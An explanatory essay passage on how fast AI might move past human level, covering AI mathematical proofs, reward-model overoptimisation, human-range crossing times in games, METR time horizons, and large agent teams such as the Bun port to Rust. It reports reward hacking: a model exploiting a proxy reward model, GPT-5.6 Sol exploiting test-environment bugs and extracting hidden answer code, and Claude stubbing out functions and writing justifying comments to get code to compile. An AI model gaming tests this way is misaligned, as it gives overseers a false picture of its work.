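People do not yet understand the proof. Alpöge admits that he released it before mastering the mathematics around it, a decision Conrad called "frankly completely outrageous". Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

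Some reports exaggerate the difficulty. Marcus, for instance, objects that the proof is 250,000 pages long, a figure from Alpöge's note. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said on 23 November that the figure was a joke about writing the proof out, and that the code contained many unnecessary parts. Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines designed to be readable and another of about 76,000. Rubinstein checked the shorter one and found no errors.

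The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the proof as found and formally verified, but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. They don't settle who should get the money when an AI did part of the work. "We haven't decided," the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said in remarks reported by The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

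### The Navier–Stokes and Erdős results

The Riemann proof came at the end of six months of rapid progress. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem.

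In September, OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The question is whether smooth flows always stay smooth or the equations can break down. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents, a much larger search than any team of mathematicians could conduct by hand.

Credit for this result is disputed. Alpöge had been working on the problem for a year with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours that rivals were close. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge had been following. Others allege that OpenAI used unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools. OpenAI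 strongly denies any wrongdoing.

The dispute affects how strongly the result supports premise 2. If the agents found the route themselves, they did what leading specialists were struggling to do. If the route came from those specialists, the agents completed someone else's plan, which is impressive but weaker evidence. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own. The Clay Institute still refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled, so this result is less firmly established than the Riemann proof.

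### When there is no cheap check

The same proof also shows the limits of these methods. A computer can check whether a proof is valid and count its lines, and within five days researchers had cut this one from 17 million lines to 76,000 while keeping it valid. The explanation of the proof is still unfinished, and no program can reliably test whether an explanation makes a mathematician understand.

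Most work, including essays, advice and business strategy, is hard to score automatically, so developers often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions as the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this can go wrong. They used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its scores. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the scores from that smaller model kept rising, but the scores from the large model rose at first and then fell, because the language model had learned to produce answers that the smaller model overrated.

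A system can also exploit the errors of human judges. Training on judges' approval can make a system better than the people who write answers, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. But once the judges can no longer tell which of two answers is better, the system learns nothing useful from their ratings. Other fields have reliable but slow tests, such as clinical trials, so the system gets few results to learn from.

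Even proof checkers, which are far more rigorous than most software tests, can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026, and people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked to, but the concern led him to create con-leche, one of the two formally verified checkers used on the Riemann proof.

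Understanding AI says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Training on checkable problems makes this kind of uneven ability likely. How far the resulting skills carry over to other work is an empirical question.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers also disagree about what this training does on problems whose answers can be checked. Some think it teaches a model new skills, while others think it makes the model more likely to use skills it had already learned through imitation.

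Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) supported the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts, sometimes hundreds.

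A simplified case shows how this can happen when training makes a model more reliable but less varied. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on one to 90 per cent and lowers the other to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent on average, against 2 per cent for the original. With 256 attempts at each, the original has a 99 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only one of the two.

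One reply is that pass@k gives too much credit for guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would probably include the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a success only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that trained models kept an advantage. But guessing can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests. They also found valid reasoning in many of the original models' rare successes.

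Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. It solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. This contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can never add new abilities, although the improvement varied between tasks and was smallest where the original model was already strong. Yue and colleagues' finding is best read as applying to particular models and training methods. The leading companies do not publish enough about their own to show whether it applies to them.

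For long tasks, making a model more reliable can have much the same effect as giving it a new ability. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes it about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. No conceivable amount of computing would be enough. If training raises the figure to 99 per cent, the model succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, which is few enough for a company to generate and test with a proof checker.

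## How quickly machines have crossed the human range

According to Premise 3, machines will move quickly from expert level to far beyond it. The most direct evidence comes from tasks at which machines were once worse than beginners and now match or beat the best people. The human range is the span of performance on a task from an ordinary beginner to the best human alive. If machines tend to cross this range in months, little time will separate the first useful systems from vastly superhuman ones. If they tend to take decades, a rapid move past expert level would need a cause that was missing in the past.

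### The dispute over its width

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein bunched together near the left, and the line continuing far to the right. People tend to picture the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends, but Yudkowsky puts them close together because they have the same brain parts and perhaps a few small genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both far more.

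Yudkowsky's essay gives no timetable, but readers soon inferred one from the picture. Scott Alexander describes an extreme version in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, in which a machine might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level on 2 January.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that collects historical evidence about AI, argues that the range of human ability is wide. The project's *The range of human intelligence* notes that on most tasks some people can do almost nothing, and that the best are often many times better than the mediocre. In a 1957 study of scientists, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

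Grace attributes the large differences in performance between such similar brains to harmful mutations, which keep arising. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. She therefore warns that differences between people are weak evidence of how fast AI will progress. She has better evidence in the record of how long machines have taken to cross the human range.

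### Ratings and crossing times

Chess has the best record because its players have numerical ratings. The Elo system predicts a player's result from d, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players have d = 0, so each expects to score 0.5. A player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent, and one with an 800-point lead has 99 per cent. A beginner is rated around 800, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. The human range in chess is therefore about five steps of 400 points.

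AI Impacts has estimated when machines entered and left the human range in several tasks:

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998 | about 2019 | about 21 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) bases its start date on a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The end date is also a matter of judgment. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list.

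AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* describes its data as somewhat unreliable. Its 1994 date marks a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) bases its end date on when AI reached a high professional level, which may be below that of the very best players.

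Engine ratings and human ratings also come from different pools of players. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so adding 100 points to every engine on a list would not change the predictions for games between them. A rating of 2902 among engines therefore may not represent the same strength as 2902 among people. The resulting error in the crossing date is probably small, because engines gained roughly 50 points a year, so a mismatch of 100 points would move the date by about two years.

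The Swedish list also shows that chess engines kept improving at nearly the same pace as they passed the best humans. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the top engine in 1984 was rated 1631. From then until Rybka, the top rating rose by an average of 58 points a year, and from 2006 to 2020 it rose by 47 a year, reaching 3558. At these rates, engines took about 12 years to go from professional level, around 2200, to Carlsen's peak, and another eight to nine years to exceed that peak by 400 points. AISafety.info describes this last step as taking just years, but in chess it took most of a decade.

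The last part of the climb was much faster in Go. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. As Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, recounts, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Solving the Elo formula for d gives

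d = 400 × log₁₀(0.89 / 0.11) ≈ 363

Chess engines needed nearly eight years to gain that many points, although points in Go and chess aren't strictly equivalent. Programs went from below professional level to far beyond the best human in about two years in Go and about two decades in chess. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, IBM's Watson went from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best in two or three years, though AI Impacts guesses that getting there from beginner level would have taken at least a decade. These shorter periods are more relevant to Premise 3 than the totals in the table, because the premise concerns only the top of the human range and the space above it.

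Image recognition is the fastest case, but the date when machines finished crossing the human range depends heavily on which humans set the standard. In the ImageNet test, a program may suggest five labels for a picture and is right if one of them fits. Five untrained people who tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had a median error rate of 19 per cent. One trained person had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. The program AlexNet reached 15.3 per cent in 2012, and another program reached 4.5 per cent in 2015.

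*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* used a tougher comparison, testing models against five trained people in a year-long experiment. Only models from 2020 matched the best of the five, and people still did better on pictures of objects. By that standard, machines took eight years to cross the human range.

### Explanations for the slow crossings

If human brains are nearly identical, it is puzzling that machines took decades to progress from the level of the worst human chess players to that of the best. Alexander finds Grace's mutation theory an incomplete explanation, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably larger than the difference between an average person and Einstein. But the theory does weaken the argument that machines should cross the human range quickly because human brains are so similar. A person who plays badly because something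 in the brain works poorly has a damaged version of a finished design, whereas engineers building a chess program don't work their way up through damaged versions of Carlsen's brain. The theory doesn't predict how long the engineers' route should take.

Another possibility is that chess is so unnatural for human brains that even good players barely use their brains' power. Alexander compares this to a child whose powerful gaming computer will only run Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator would be very slow, and a better design could make it much faster. On this theory, people should vary less at tasks that brains evolved to do, such as seeing and moving, and machines should cross the human range quickly at those tasks. Image recognition roughly fits this prediction, but driving did not when Alexander wrote, because self-driving cars had been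 stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

He also suggests that machines spend little time at a truly human level. Even within a single task, their abilities may be uneven but average out to somewhere in the human range. Self-driving cars, for example, had quicker reflexes than people but coped worse with ice. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, defends a general version of this view, in which AI combines superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make.

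Alexander finds it surprising that such averages fall within the human range so often. A reader of his blog gave a good explanation, which is that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning. Electronic calculators were far better than people at long multiplication from the start, so the two never spent decades competing at arithmetic. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that it has not properly investigated arithmetic. Its record may therefore leave out many of the fastest crossings.

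Alexander's remaining suggestion is that the human range is enormous, and that Einstein may be as far above the average person as the average person is above a mouse. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, has some evidence for and against this. One contributor cites work from 1935 by the psychologist David Wechsler, who compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities that can be measured on an absolute scale. The best were often only two or three times better than the worst.

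Another contributor cites a 1960s study of how many trials it took to learn to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The difference between the monkeys and the children (710 trials) is slightly larger than the difference between the children and the best humans (622). The ratios reverse that order, since the monkeys needed 1.9 times as many trials as the children, who needed 5.5 times as many as the best humans. The width of the human range therefore depends partly on whether it is measured by differences or ratios, and neither measures how many years of engineering each step requires.

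A more useful distinction is between learning ability and competence. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* argues that people learn at fairly similar speeds but end up with very different skills because they practise different things. Carlsen, for example, has played chess for several hours a day since he was five. A mouse couldn't learn the game however long it practised. On this account, Yudkowsky is roughly right about learning ability and Grace is right about competence.

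The same distinction helps explain the machine record. AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in Go in three days of training. The 30 years in the table are how long people took to invent a program that could learn that well. Whether a future system crosses the range in days or decades therefore depends on whether people must first invent a better learning method.

### The recent record

Yudkowsky has conceded that language models took longer than he expected to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but he notes that this took only about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history. Tests of these models measure different parts of that progress, and some measure something else entirely.

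Machines have crossed the human range most clearly in answering science questions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that in early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and that two years later they outscored people who had or were studying for PhDs in those subjects. Someone with no scientific training would also be guessing, so the models went from the bottom of the human range to the level of an ordinary specialist in about two years. The best scientists might do much better than that.

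The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the institute Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had found errors and cut the original 50 problems to a corrected set of 43. Most people would score zero on either version, so the test shows AI reaching the top of the human range but not its earlier progress through the rest of that range. The same is largely true of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where two AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Its contestants are already among the best school-age mathematicians in the world.

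ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and humans can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score on the standard set-up rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers. These scores show machines catching up on a task that people find manageable, but even a perfect score would not show how far a system had surpassed people.

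### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which has no upper limit. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the main results for software tasks: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

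From o1 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling about every 3.4 months. But METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon would have doubled every 4.8 months at the low end of that range and every 2.1 months at the high end. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole series since 2019.

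The horizon measures how much of a competent programmer's work a model can do unaided, not where the model ranks between beginner and champion. A competent programmer can do both the 4-minute task and the 12-hour one, while someone who has never programmed can do neither. A model with a long horizon may therefore have only ordinary skill.

A success rate of 50 per cent is also too low for most jobs. METR's first results for GPT-5, relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gave a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. METR fits these results with an S-shaped curve like the Elo formula, with task length in place of the opponent's strength. Extending the curve through those two points gives about 9 minutes at 90 per cent and half a minute at 99 per cent. These last two figures are extrapolations, but they show why a model with a horizon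 of hours may still need someone to check its work. A low success rate matters much less where a program can do the checking.

By mid-2026 models were also becoming too capable for the tasks used to measure them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so estimates beyond that length are unstable. METR (2026) also found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such runs.

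Lee also objects that METR and most other testers use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real work often depends on other people, has changing goals and ends in disagreement about whether the result was any good. The testers' tasks also suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so rapid improvement on them may overstate progress elsewhere.

METR addressed part of this objection in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when they needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests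 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Another METR study compares people and machines by cost. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimates that each further 1 per cent gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised version. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The budget above which people were the cheaper option ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The human figure is very uncertain, since it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI's guesses, but on this task models had reached the human range without surpassing the best people.

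### Fast progress and sudden progress

Progress can be fast without being sudden. A sudden advance, or discontinuity, is a jump well above the earlier trend. One way to measure it is to count how many years of progress at the old rate it equals. If chess engines were gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one appeared 500 points above the rest, that would be a ten-year discontinuity.

Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and AISafety.info uses them too. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War held a few tons of explosive, while the bomb dropped on Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons. Alexander adds that a hydrogen bomb is very hard to invent, but once somebody has invented one, making a bigger one only takes more hydrogen. If general intelligence works like that, progress could be slow until some critical point and then very quick. He concedes that this doesn't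 match AI so far, where each better chess engine took a lot more work.

Most areas progress continuously, as AISafety.info concedes. Even AlexNet, which began the rapid rise in image recognition, does not count as a large jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that it was less than ten years ahead of the trend, although the trend rested on only two years of competition results. Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of the previous leader, released two months earlier. If horizons normally double every four months, Opus 4.6 was only two months ahead of schedule, which is less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

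Test scores can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model's skill rises at a constant rate on the Elo scale and every question in a test is equally hard. When the model is rated 500 points below the questions, a gain of 100 points raises its score from 5 to 9 per cent. When it is rated 50 points below, the same gain raises its score from 43 to 57 per cent. Part of the steep rise on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 may come from this effect. It would also make scores flatten near 100 per cent while skill kept growing.

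Continuous progress gives people some warning, because they see weaker systems before stronger ones, but how much warning depends on the speed of progress. If the amount of work a model can do doubled every four months, models would go from doing an hour's work to doing a 40-hour week's work in 21 months, without any sudden jump.

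## What copying and speed add to human-level skill

A model no more skilled than one expert could still outperform any human organisation, because a company could run a great many copies of it. Raising and educating a chemist takes more than twenty years, whereas a company can copy a trained model, with all its skill, by loading its parameters onto another computer. Copies can also run faster than people think, work without rest and all receive the same improvement at once. If these advantages are enough for superhuman performance, the transition in premise 3 could take only as long as finding computers to run the copies.

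### How many copies a company could run

The computers that train a model can run it afterwards, and training needs so much computing power that they can run many copies. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model uses N parameters for each token, generating a token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token, with 2N to make a prediction and 4N to work out how to adjust the parameters, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

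A cluster of computers that finishes this in T seconds performs 6ND/T operations a second. Dividing by the cost of generating one token gives the number of tokens it can generate each second:

(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. Suppose the number of training tokens, D, is 15 trillion and the training time, T, is 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The cluster could then generate 5.8 million tokens a second, enough to run about 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

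These inputs are illustrative. Ten tokens a second is roughly 450 English words a minute, about three times as fast as people speak. The same cluster could instead run 58,000 copies at 100 tokens a second, which would be better for tasks whose steps must be done in order. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, as many hours as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs.

In practice the number of copies would be much lower, partly because agents read far more than they write. In one large software project in 2026, copies of Claude read 8.6 new tokens for every token they wrote. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so including the tokens read reduces the estimate from 580,000 copies to about 60,000.

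Computers are also less efficient at generating text than at training. During training they can process many tokens at once, which keeps the processors busy. When a copy generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the processors spend much of their time waiting for parameters to load from memory. Running many copies at once helps, because parameters loaded once can be used for all of them. But each copy also needs memory for its context, the text it has read and written so far, so long contexts leave room for fewer copies. If these losses cut the total to a quarter, 15,000 copies would remain, working as many hours as 63,000 full-time employees.

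A company would also have to take this computing power away from paying customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

### From one worker to eight billion

If computing power grows tenfold a year, going from one human's worth to all of humanity's takes about a decade, as AISafety.info says. Ten years of such growth multiplies the starting amount by 10 billion, and there are about 8.2 billion people. But a company with the first human-level model would start with more than one copy. If it started with 60,000, matching humanity would take just over five years.

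The growth rate is less certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of effective training compute at over tenfold a year, but that measures the ability to train better models, not to run more copies of the same one. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the hardware capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would take 15 years to grow from the equivalent of one human to the equivalent of all humans, or just under eight years if it started at the equivalent of 60,000. Better software would shorten this. If it cut the computing needed to run a model of the same skill by two-thirds each year, the combined growth would be almost 14-fold a year.

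At rates like these, AI could go from doing a negligible share of the world's thinking to doing most of it within a few years. If AI did 1 per cent as much thinking as humanity and grew tenfold a year, it would match humanity in two years and do a hundred times as much after four. This assumes that an hour of a copy's work is worth an hour of a person's, and that adding copies adds useful work. Companies have now run enough agents together to give some evidence on both assumptions.

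### The Bun port

The best-documented case is the translation of Bun, a JavaScript tool, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, which had 535,496 lines of Zig, in 11 days in May 2026. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory-management mistakes, which Rust can often detect before a program runs.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them up as a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. He used about 50 of these automated workflows over the project. At most four ran at once, each with 16 copies of Claude, so about 64 copies were working at the peak.

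None of the code worked at first. One attempt to compile it produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided up and fixed. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. The first full automated run had failures in 972 test files, and two days later 23 were still failing. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

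Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. If 64 copies ran throughout the 11 days, they worked about 17,000 hours in total. On these figures, each copy did less per hour than an engineer, but the project finished about 33 times faster because many copies worked around the clock. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, an average of 11 a second each, which is close to the 10 assumed in the calculation above.

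Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his estimate of how long the work would have taken people is not independent. The result is easier to check. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

Translating software is also close to ideal work for a large group of agents because, as Anthropic (2026) points out, it divides into thousands of parts that agents can work on at the same time, the old code specifies exactly what the new code should do, and tests can check the result. In another case, Mike Krieger of Anthropic used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He ran the whole translation three times, discarding the first two versions and improving the rules after each, which few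 managers would ask human engineers to do.

### Shared lessons

A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so a discovery by one copy doesn't automatically reach the others. A company can include the discovery in later training and give every copy the new parameters. It can also write the discovery down where every copy will read it, which is much quicker.

The Bun port used the second method. Every copy could read the translation guide, and when reviewers kept finding the same mistake, the fix was to add a sentence to the guide and have Claude redo the affected files. At one point, Claude was replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders so that the code would compile, and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A human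 organisation can circulate a new rule just as fast, but it can't make everyone reread the rule before each task.

The same method also spreads errors. A bad rule in the guide would have affected all 1,448 files, so Sumner tested the rules on three files first. According to Anthropic, that test caught two critical problems.

### Shared mistakes

Copies of one model also start with the same misconceptions, which makes their votes less useful than those of the eleven independent experts who reached 92 per cent. Suppose a misconception makes every copy wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and each copy independently answers the rest correctly 87.5 per cent of the time. Each copy is then right 70 per cent of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7), like each of those experts. But eleven copies reach only 80 per cent by voting, and adding more copies cannot raise their accuracy above that.

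When DeepSeek's R1-Zero attempted each AIME competition question many times, taking its most common answer removed just over half of its errors. On the other questions it had got wrong, the most common answer was also wrong, so more attempts by the same model would probably not have helped.

The Bun port had errors that look like shared blind spots. Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code had a check that ran an instruction and confirmed its result. Rust removes the matching check, along with the instruction inside it, from the released version of a program. Two copies of Claude had reviewed every line, and the tests had passed. Human reviewers might have missed this error too, so the case doesn't prove that copies are worse at checking one another than people are.

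But copies don't have to behave identically. Sumner gave the reviewers only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and told them to assume it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that some of the code, which had compiled and looked plausible, released memory that another part of the program still needed. Giving copies of one model different information and instructions can therefore help them catch some of each other's mistakes, though this can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

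### Coordination and human attention

Members of a large group also get in each other's way. If every member of a group of n has to coordinate with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 2,016 for 64 agents and about 450 million for 30,000. About two minutes into Sumner's first full run, one copy of Claude set aside unfinished changes in the shared code, another brought changes back, and then a command discarded unfinished work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the copies between four separate versions of the code. After that, the copies coordinated mostly through lists of files and errors, so they had little need to communicate directly.

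Research is harder to divide up in this way, but Anthropic now uses agents for it on a much larger scale. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automatic check screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

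People have become the main constraint on how much work AI agents do. In an October 2026 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that agents directed by employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Yet Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Without the waiting, the same sessions could have held up to five times as much work. Setting up and supervising agents took 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn.

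One engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Engineers were submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, though more code is not necessarily better code, according to the study. According to Inc. Russia, even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced. Technical staff were also spending 16 per cent more time in meetings than a year before, though the company's rapid growth may also have contributed to this.

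Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If a share s of the work has to stay at human speed and the rest becomes n times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If people must do a share s of the work, the whole job can get at most 1/s times faster, however many copies do the rest. If that share is a fifth, the limit is five times faster. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. People could then do at most 1 per cent of the original work in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second. The same article reports that human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

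A company could remove this constraint by letting agents approve each other's work, but an agent might miss a mistake that it would have made itself, since the agents are copies. That risk is smaller where a program can check the results, as in the Bun port.

### Many ordinary minds and one great one

Many ordinary minds might not equal a great one, even with perfect coordination. Sotala notes Bostrom's example of animals that can't reach human abilities even when people train them intensively. A thousand chimpanzees would be no better at algebra than one. More copies don't help if a problem needs an idea that none of them could have or recognise.

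Unlike the chimpanzees, human-level copies could write down partial results and build on them, which is how ordinary scientists have together produced knowledge that no individual could have. They could also try far more approaches than a human team, as OpenAI's 10,000 agents reportedly did on the Navier–Stokes problem. A large group of expert-level copies could therefore plausibly outperform any laboratory in fields where problems can be divided up and results are easy to check. The case is weaker for work such as choosing a research direction, where a thousand competent proposals may be less useful than one very good one.

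Today's agents can't show how much copying and speed would add to human-level skill, because they don't yet match human experts across a whole job. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models on real tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are therefore not equivalent to 30,000 extra researchers. METR estimates that the agents and the company's other uses of AI have helped it progress about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Better agents should contribute more, but each additional researcher tends to add less than the one before, and copies still have to wait for physical experiments.

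## AI systems that improve AI systems

When copies of a model do AI research, they produce a better model, which can then do more of the research, whereas translating software or proving theorems leaves the model's own ability unchanged. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, and AISafety.info considers it the most important reason to expect AI to advance quickly from human level to superintelligence.

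AI can help improve itself in many ways. Ord lists designing better chips, making training more efficient, adjusting a model's own parameters and rewriting the program that turns a model into an agent. Some of this already happens on a small scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent.

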